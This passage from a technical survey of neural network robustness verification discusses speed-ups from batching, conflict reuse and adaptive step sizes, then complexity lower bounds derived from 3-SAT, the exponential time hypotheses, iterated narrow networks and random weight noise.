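These experiments used up to 75,000 regions per picture, about a hundred times as many as the 729 patches on an MNIST picture. The time spent building templates hardly matters at that scale, yet the largest speed-up was 2.10, with 98.6% of regions matching. This is not a controlled comparison, because the regions and networks differ from those in the earlier work, but the result agrees with the formula, in which adding regions cannot raise the speed-up beyond a fixed limit.

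### One proof for many sets of pixels

The limit L/k disappears if k is zero. A template at layer 0 is a larger input region that contains the smaller ones, so one proof about it covers them all. Calzone and CoverD, the tools that generated the regions for the FastCert experiments, work this way. They verify that a network withstands arbitrary changes to any t pixels, where t is small.

The pixels of an MNIST picture form about 80 million sets of three, but a proof that lets 100 pixels change at once covers all 161,700 sets of three among them. In principle, about 495 such proofs could be enough. The real number is higher because the sets of 100 overlap and the tools have to try smaller sets whenever a proof fails. According to Das and colleagues, the tools can produce tens to hundreds of thousands of queries per picture. This is hundreds or thousands of times fewer than 80 million, a much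 larger reduction than any template achieved.

The saving can also increase as more pixels are allowed to change. Going from three pixels to four multiplies the number of sets by 195, but the minimum number of 100-pixel proofs by only about eight. The number of proofs could therefore grow more slowly than the number of sets, provided the verifier can still prove regions in which 100 pixels change. This is a best-case calculation, not a measured result. The saving also depends on the network being safe for changes to many more than three or four pixels, since a single failure in a set of 100 pixels rules out a proof for that set.

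### Verifying similar regions in batches

Templates work with one-pass verifiers, which may return "unknown". *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, a complete verifier that shares work between boxes around different pictures.

The simplest approach, enclosing several boxes in one larger box, would fail on MNIST because the larger box would include pictures that the network gets wrong. Even the closest two pictures in the MNIST test set differ by 0.33 in at least one pixel, which is usually far more than the radius of interest, so a box that contains both would also contain many pictures unlike either.

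BaVerLy instead computes bounds for each region separately up to an intermediate layer and merges them there. It groups pictures of the same class that activate mostly the same neurons. A mixed-integer solver then handles the remaining layers for the whole group. If the solver finds a possible failure, the encoding identifies which region may be unsafe. BaVerLy analyses that region separately and continues with the others, using information from the failed attempt to shorten both searches.

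Badly chosen groups can slow verification, because merged bounds are wider and may make more neurons unstable. Suppose eight regions have k unstable neurons each. Verifying them separately takes at most 8 × 2^k = 2^(k+3) cases. If merging them adds three unstable neurons, the group also takes up to 2^(k+3) cases, so merging saves nothing in the worst case. For a group of 64 regions, six extra unstable neurons would be enough to remove the worst-case saving. BaVerLy therefore adjusts the group size as it runs, favouring sizes that have worked well so far. This made it 2.5 times as fast.

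On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying the regions one by one. In the best case it was 4.1 times as fast and reduced the total time from 24 hours to 6. These averages support a constant-factor speedup. The total time would grow more slowly than the number of pictures only if the groups kept getting larger as pictures were added. A denser collection of pictures would contain closer neighbours, which could help, but even a few extra unstable neurons can cancel the gain.

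### Conflicts carried from one radius to another

Branch and bound discards a case once it proves the case contains no failure. The on/off states that define the case form a conflict, a combination of states that no failure in the region can have. Verifiers normally don't save their conflicts when a run ends, but Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues keep them for later runs on the same network (*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, 2026).

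A conflict stays valid when the region shrinks, because if no failure in a region has a certain combination of states, then no failure in any part of that region has it either. The conflict may not stay valid when the region grows, because the new inputs could include a failure with that combination.

For example, removing the second neuron from the two-neuron network leaves the margin 1.5 − ReLU(x). At r = 1, the margin is at least 0.5 when the neuron is on, so "neuron on" is a conflict. It is still a conflict at r = 0.5. But at r = 2, the margin falls to −0.5 while the neuron is on, so reusing the conflict would make the verifier miss a real failure.

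Some conflicts hold at every radius. For example, the first neuron in the original two-neuron network can never be off while the second is on. Elsaleh and colleagues don't look for such conflicts, and their verifier inherits conflicts only from regions that contain the new region.

Reusing conflicts is mainly useful for finding the largest safe radius. Suppose the verifier finds a failure at radius 0.08 and proves radius 0.04 safe. When it then tries 0.06, it can reuse the conflicts from 0.08 but not those from 0.04. A logic solver stores the conflicts and applies them during the search. If a conflict excludes the combination "A on, B on" and the verifier assumes A is on, the solver immediately sets B to off.

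Elsaleh and colleagues tested conflict reuse on 1,000 MNIST images, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. It reduced the average time for a radius search from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speed-up. With reuse, 185 searches finished within the time limit, up from 160.

Conflicts also carry over when a verifier cuts a region into smaller boxes, since every box lies inside the original region. Reusing them reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speed-up, in tests on 491 queries about a controller for docking spacecraft. Both experiments support constant-factor savings. The radius search involves regions of different sizes, but the reported time is for the whole search, so it doesn't show how time grows with region size.

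The rule does not cover verification at ever larger radii, because the verifier would need to reuse conflicts from a small region in a larger one, where most of them may no longer hold. Once it has proved the small region safe, the verifier can skip that region, but in high dimensions the small region is a tiny fraction of the larger region's volume.

The savings within a single branch-and-bound search can also have a fixed limit. The method in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits several neurons at once to skip intermediate cases that the verifier probably cannot prove yet. A search that ends with m proved cases normally computes 2m − 1 bounds. Even with perfect predictions, the method must still compute a bound for each of the m proved cases, so it always avoids fewer than half of the bounds. In the experiments, it reduced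 the average time by 17–30%, with a maximum reduction of 44.7%.

### Proof velocity

Few studies model how proof time depends on the region's size. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) does so for changes in brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness. If only brightness changes, the region is one-dimensional, and its size is the largest permitted change, which the paper calls the diameter.

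Their program, VeeP, covers this range in steps. In each step, an ordinary one-pass verifier tries to prove the next stretch of brightness values safe. Small steps are quick but many are needed, while large ones may take too long or fail. To choose the step size, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen define proof velocity as the diameter proved safe in a step divided by the time the step takes. A failed step has a velocity of zero.

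For small networks and steps, each proof takes about the same time, so velocity rises in proportion to the step size. With larger ones, the verifier has to do more work to tighten its bounds, and the measured time grows roughly exponentially. If a step of size d takes time c·e^(βd), its velocity is

d / (c·e^(βd))

This is highest at d = 1/β. For example, suppose β = 100 and the brightness can change by up to 0.2. With time in units of c:

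| Step size | Number of steps | Time per step | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 100 | 1.22 | 122 |
| 0.005 | 40 | 1.65 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 2.72 | 54 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 7.39 | 74 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 148 | 594 |
| 0.2 | 1 | about 4.9 × 10^8 | about 4.9 × 10^8 |

At the best step size, covering a diameter D takes a total time of eβcD. In this model, cutting the range into steps therefore makes the time grow linearly with the diameter, rather than exponentially as it would for a single proof of the whole range. For the growth to be sublinear, the steps would have to get larger, or quicker to verify for their size, as the verifier moves away from the original picture.

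The fastest step is useful only if the proof succeeds, so VeeP also predicts the verifier's lower bound on the margin. In the measurements, this bound was close to a constant minus a term that grows exponentially with the step size. VeeP chooses the step with the highest predicted velocity among those with a positive predicted bound. In practice, this is the smaller of 1/β and a value near the largest step that should succeed.

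VeeP estimates both curves from its most recent steps and from the margin at its current position, which takes only one evaluation of the network to compute. In one ImageNet example with a target brightness change of 0.2, it began with steps of 0.0001 and 0.001 and used them to predict a best next step of 0.0028. If a step fails, VeeP tries a smaller one, and it stops when even a step of 0.00001 fails. Wrong predictions waste time but can't produce a false proof, because VeeP counts only the stretches that the verifier has proved safe.

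Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen set each target at the nearest failure they could find, so the regions were as large as possible. Most tests had a 90-minute limit. On average, VeeP proved at least 96% of the diameter safe in 29 minutes, while repeated halving proved 74% in 54 minutes and equal steps proved 73% in 62 minutes.

A second experiment, without a time limit, measured how long each method took to cover between 10% and 98% of the distance to the failure. VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as halving and 10.2 times as fast as equal steps. These ratios support the view that VeeP saves a constant factor over other ways of dividing the range. VeeP took only 1.2 times as long as an idealised version that always took the best next step. Better predictions could therefore save little more time, and a lower growth rate would probably have to come from the underlying verifier.

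Each additional feature adds a dimension to the region. To verify brightness and contrast together, VeeP has to cover a rectangle with small squares. On one MNIST network, the average time rose from 0.5 minutes for brightness alone to 26.1 minutes for both features, although the diameters were similar, and on another it rose from 1.9 to 54.5 minutes. With T features, a diameter D for each and a smallest step s, the number of successful steps can reach (D/s)^T, which is proportional to the region's volume.

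## Limits that hold for every algorithm

For each method so far, there are networks on which the running time grows steeply with the region, but these examples only show the limits of that method. Complexity theory gives limits that apply to every algorithm, including those nobody has invented yet. Almost all of these limits rest on conjectures, the best known being that P and NP are different.

### Turning a formula into a network

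The standard proof that verification is hard starts from 3-SAT, a logic problem. A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause true.

There are 2^n assignments, but checking any one of them is quick. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means it is in NP and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Such an algorithm would make NP equal to P, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

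Verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT because a small network can represent a formula. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, do this with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and its negation has the value 1 − x. Each clause becomes a neuron that computes ReLU(1 − the sum of its three literals). This is 1 if all three literals are false and 0 if at least one is true. Two more neurons per variable compute |x − 1/2|, which reaches 1/2 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Written as a margin, the network is

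w(x) = n/2 − Σ |x_i − 1/2| + Σ ReLU(1 − sum of the literals in clause j)

The margin is never negative. It is zero only when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Since a margin of zero counts as unsafe, a bad input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

For the clauses "a or b or c" and "not a or not b or c", the clause neurons compute ReLU(1 − a − b − c) and ReLU(a + b − c − 1). The input (1, 1, 0) makes the second clause false, so the margin there is 1. The input (1, 0, 0) satisfies both clauses, so the margin is 0 and the region is unsafe.

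Approximating the minimum margin is also hard, because a program that found it only to within 0.4 could solve 3-SAT. If no assignment satisfies the formula, and each clause contains three different variables, the margin is at least 1 everywhere. To see this, suppose we round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1. Some clause is then false, so its three literals are all 0. Before rounding, they had the values d₁, d₂ and d₃, which are the distances by which rounding moved them. These distances add d₁ + d₂ + d₃ to the margin, and the clause neuron adds at least 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃), so together they add at least 1.

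This network has 2n + m ReLU neurons and one output. Sälzer and Lange also prove that verification remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) when every weight and bias is zero, a fixed negative value or a fixed positive value.

### Errors in the earlier proofs

Katz and colleagues gave the first proof of NP-completeness in their 2017 paper on Reluplex, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both the proof of membership in NP and the proof of NP-hardness. To show membership, Katz and colleagues guess a bad input and run the network to check it. This works only if some bad input has few enough digits to write down in polynomial time, which they did not prove. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the on/off state of every neuron, which leaves a linear program. If a linear program has a solution, it has one with polynomially many digits.

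The other half of the proof needs a way to force every input to 0 or 1. For a small ε, the original used

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1)

and claimed that this stays between 0 and ε only when x is near 0 or 1. But at x = 1/2 it is 0. Setting every input to 1/2 gives the literals in each clause a sum of 1.5, so even an unsatisfiable formula would appear satisfiable. The version with |x − 1/2| removes this error, and Katz and colleagues also corrected it in a longer paper in 2021.

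Ruan and colleagues' proof for DeepGO also has errors in both halves. Their reduction represents true by 1 and false by −1. A clause neuron adds ReLU(x) for each plain variable and ReLU(−x) for each negated one, so its value is positive exactly when at least one literal is true. The function w is the negative of the smallest clause value. They conclude that the formula is satisfiable if and only if w cannot reach 0, but w is 0 for every formula when all inputs are 0. In fact, the formula is satisfiable exactly when the minimum of w is below 0, and the reduction works with this correction.

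The proof that DeepGO's problem belongs to NP is harder to rescue. It guesses which inputs have to change and in what order, then optimises them one at a time. Consider

w(x₁, x₂) = |x₁ − x₂| − 0.1(x₁ + x₂)

on the unit square, starting from (0, 0). If only x₁ changes, w is 0.9x₁, which is lowest at 0. The same holds for x₂. The search therefore stays at 0 for every choice and order of inputs, but the true minimum is −0.2, at (1, 1). DeepGO's actual nested search would find it, but nesting multiplies the work at each level, so the procedure no longer runs in polynomial time.

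A known Lipschitz constant K and a tolerance t allow a simpler proof. The guess is the input itself, rounded to a grid with spacing of about t/K. On a unit box, this takes about log₂(K/t) bits per input coordinate, and one evaluation of the network checks the guess.

The reduction by Ruan and colleagues produces a network with n inputs and 2n + m hidden neurons, so both numbers grow with the formula. It therefore does not support their claim that NP-completeness "with respect to the input dimensions" is an advantage over methods that depend on the number of neurons.

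### Hard cases with a gentle slope and a wide margin

The first section proposed a bound of the form p(N, n) · g(size), where p is a polynomial in the numbers of neurons and inputs, for networks with a limited Lipschitz constant and a margin that stays away from zero. A network from Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, leads to an obstacle. It uses four neurons per clause. If a clause's literals have the values a, b and c, the clause contributes

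(2/3)·[ReLU(a − 1/2) + ReLU(b − 1/2) + ReLU(c − 1/2)] − ReLU((a + b + c − 1)/3)

Soltanalian proves that the largest possible total over the unit box is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. On 18 small random formulas, a mixed-integer solver found this value, up to rounding. The proof then uses Håstad's 2001 theorem that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The largest total is m/3 for the satisfiable formulas and at most 0.3m for the others.

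A further calculation, which does not come from Soltanalian's paper, shows what this implies for region size. Let g(x) be the total and define the margin as

w(x) = 19/60 − g(x)/m

Changing every input by at most t changes each clause's contribution by at most t, so this margin has Lipschitz constant 1 for L∞ distance. Its minimum over the box is −1/60 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1/60 otherwise. At the centre of the box the margin is 29/60, so a single evaluation proves the network safe at every radius below 29/60, or about 0.483. Deciding whether it is safe at radius 0.5 is NP-hard.

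The radius, the volume, the Lipschitz constant and the smallest gap around zero are the same for every formula. In the proposed bound, g(size) would therefore be a constant, and the verifier would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, no such bound exists for this class of networks when "size" means radius or volume, even if g grows extremely fast, and the running time must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the network.

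### Measuring by the number of points

The number of points does grow with the formula, so it allows a finer comparison. If each of n inputs can only be 0 or 1, the region contains M = 2^n points. The neurons that compute |x − 1/2| are then unnecessary, and the margin is the number of false clauses. Testing every point takes M evaluations.

Since n = log₂ M, a verifier that ran in time polynomial in log M and the size of the network would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. This follows directly from the hardness results discussed here, though none of the papers states its result in terms of M.

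A more modest goal is a running time of

M^(1−δ) · p(size of the network)

where p is a polynomial and δ is a fixed number above 0. With δ = 0.1 and n = 100, the first factor is 2^90 instead of 2^100, a saving of about a thousand times. The assumption that P and NP differ does not exclude this, but a stronger conjecture does.

In k-SAT, each clause has up to k literals instead of three. For every fixed k, there are algorithms that need fewer than 2^n steps, but their known advantage shrinks as k grows. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that this is unavoidable, meaning that for every δ > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in about 2^((1−δ)n) steps.

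A clause with k literals still needs only one neuron, ReLU(1 − the sum of its k literals). The verifier would therefore solve k-SAT, for every k, in 2^((1−δ)n) steps times a polynomial. For large n, the polynomial is smaller than 2^(δn/2), so the total is less than 2^((1−δ/2)n) steps. Since δ/2 doesn't depend on k, this would refute the hypothesis. So if the hypothesis is true, no verifier achieves such a running time for all ReLU networks. The hypothesis is less widely believed than P ≠ NP, so this is a weaker reason to give up on the goal.

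The limit also holds when inputs can take more than two values. If x can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, it can represent two binary variables. The network recovers one of them as ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2) and the other as ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2).

The same idea works with a single input. Let x be a whole number from 0 to 2^B − 1. Its leading binary digit is

ReLU(x − 2^(B−1) + 1) − ReLU(x − 2^(B−1))

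The network subtracts this digit's contribution from x and repeats the step for the next digit. After about B layers it has recovered B variables, and one more layer checks the clauses. The region is now a row of M = 2^B points on a line, so its length is almost proportional to M. DeepGO's search over one input takes time at most proportional to the length. Under the hypothesis, no method can improve this to the length to the power 0.99 for every deep network, even if it reads the weights. (The size of the network must include the digits of its weights, and the inputs are whole numbers.)

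### What the hypothesis leaves open

Nothing above rules out speedups smaller than a fixed power of M. For example, a running time of M/2^√n would be sublinear in the number of points. For 784 black-or-white pixels, it would reduce the number of steps by a factor of 2^28, or about 270 million, but still leave more than 10^227.

Verification may be much faster for restricted networks. In a 3-SAT formula, each clause rules out one of the eight combinations of its three variables. An algorithm can pick a clause, try the other seven combinations, simplify the formula and repeat. This takes at most about 7^(n/3) steps, or 1.91^n, which is roughly M^0.94. The best known randomised algorithms take about 1.31^n steps, or M^0.39. Verification is therefore sublinear in the number of points for networks built from 3-SAT formulas. The argument from the hypothesis requires clause neurons that combine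 more and more inputs as δ gets smaller.

The hypothesis also concerns only ordinary computers, so the square-root saving from Grover's algorithm does not contradict it.

Most of these reductions apply only when many inputs can vary. If only ten pixels can change, each by at most one grey level, the region contains 3^10 = 59,049 images, and a computer can test them all. If a few inputs vary continuously, the running time depends on how many neurons and layers the network has.

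### Few inputs and many layers

*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* gives an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer that takes polynomial time for any fixed number of inputs, but the exponent grows with that number. For n inputs and N neurons, a running time of 2^n · N³ would be far better. With ten inputs and 1,000 neurons, it is about 10^12, compared with 10^30 for N^n.

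Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that no such improvement is possible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis, which is weaker than the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, is the assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) grows more slowly than n, as √n does. For networks with one hidden layer, it implies that when the running time is written as a power of the network's size, the exponent must grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs.

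The proof starts from a graph, a set of nodes with edges between some of them, in which every node has one of k colours. The problem is to find one node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes share an edge. Froese and colleagues build a network with only k inputs, one per colour:

1. Give each node a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13 have this property.
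2. For each input, add a function that rises to 1 at the numbers of the nodes of that colour and is 0 a short distance away.
3. For each pair of inputs, add a function that rises to 1 when their sum matches an edge between those two colours.

The maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph contains the required nodes, and at least 1 lower otherwise. For three colours, the maximum is either 6 or at most 5. A graph with 100 nodes and 1,000 edges needs 3,300 neurons.

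Depth has a similar effect. If a network has h hidden layers with N neurons each, an algorithm can list all its linear pieces in about N^(hn) steps, times a polynomial factor. Under the same hypothesis, the exponent must grow in proportion to n when h is fixed, and in proportion to h when n is fixed. Froese and colleagues also report that if the number of layers can grow, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with a single continuous input ever has a positive output.

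The paper calls listing the pieces "essentially optimal", but its result still allows an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than the number of pieces. One hidden layer of N neurons with n inputs creates at most about N^n pieces. An algorithm that took the square root of this number, N^(n/2), would still have an exponent proportional to n, so it would not contradict the hypothesis. The result rules out only algorithms whose running time grows more slowly than every fixed positive power of the maximum number of pieces.

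Approximating a network's Lipschitz constant K within any constant factor is also NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate of K within a factor of ten for every network.

### Repeating a narrow network

A network can be hard to verify even if every layer is narrow. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study ReLU networks with four inputs between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons in each hidden layer. They feed the network's output back in as its next input, as happens when a neural controller steers a system step by step. They ask whether any starting point in a given box reaches a forbidden box.

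| Limit on the number of repetitions | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| T, written as T marks | NP-complete |
| T, written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable |

Writing T in binary makes the problem harder because 20 digits can describe about a million repetitions. NEXP is the version of NP that allows exponential instead of polynomial time. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this result, unlike the earlier ones, does not depend on an unproven conjecture. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

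In the proofs, the network simulates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. One input stores the tape to the left of the machine's current position, and another stores the machine's state and the rest of the tape. Both encode the tape in base 4 using only the digits 1 and 3. This leaves gaps between valid numbers, so a continuous function can read the leading digit. A third input is working memory. Most points in the input box contain invalid digits, so a fourth coordinate records whether the network has read one. The forbidden box contains only points where this coordinate is zero, so an invalid starting point can't count as a failure.

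The undecidability result starts from a single point, so the difficulty comes entirely from the unlimited number of repetitions, not from the size of the region. The region does matter for the NP-completeness result, because the box contains every possible tape. This result also applies to an ordinary network without repetition, if it has four neurons per layer and enough layers.

All the ReLU results assume exact arithmetic with rational weights. Each shift of the tape multiplies a number and its rounding error by 4. A double-precision number holds 53 binary digits, so 26 shifts use up almost all of them. Bournez and colleagues have a version that allows for small errors and covers smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and networks with six neurons per layer. The problem is still NP-complete even when the verifier only has to distinguish networks that come within δ of the forbidden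 region from those that always stay more than 2δ away.

These constructions need steep slopes. With four inputs, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a margin of at least 1/60, a black-box method can cover the unit box with 30^4 = 810,000 evaluations, however many layers the network has. A network with so few inputs can be hard to verify only if its slope is large or its margin is small. With many inputs, as in the example based on Soltanalian's network, verification is hard even with a gentle slope and a wide margin.

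Bournez and colleagues believe that a network applied repeatedly is easier to verify over long runs if it never increases the distance between two points, but they have not proved it. Verification takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer, and they leave open whether it is hard with two.

### Random noise in the weights

All these reductions set the weights to encode a difficult problem, which training does not do, so the hard cases might depend on exact coincidences between weights that would never occur in practice. Soltanalian tests this idea by adding independent random noise to every weight and bias of the 3-SAT network. The noise has a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, while the original values lie between −1 and 1.

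The noise rarely changes the verdict. For a formula with m clauses, the total is at least m/60, or about 0.0167m, above or below the safety threshold, while the noise changes it by at most about 0.009m on average. The probability that the noise changes the verdict is at most e^(−m/8), which is 0.03% for 64 clauses and falls quickly as m grows.

A complete verifier that took polynomial time on average over the noise, for every starting network, would give a fast randomised algorithm for 3-SAT, and so for every problem in NP. Most researchers consider that almost as unlikely as P = NP. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which each neuron has at most three inputs.

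This rules out exact coincidences as the only reason some networks are hard to verify. It does not show that trained networks are hard to verify, nor does Soltanalian claim this, because the noise is small and the starting network still encodes a formula. Training can change the weights much more, and in directions that make a network easier to verify.
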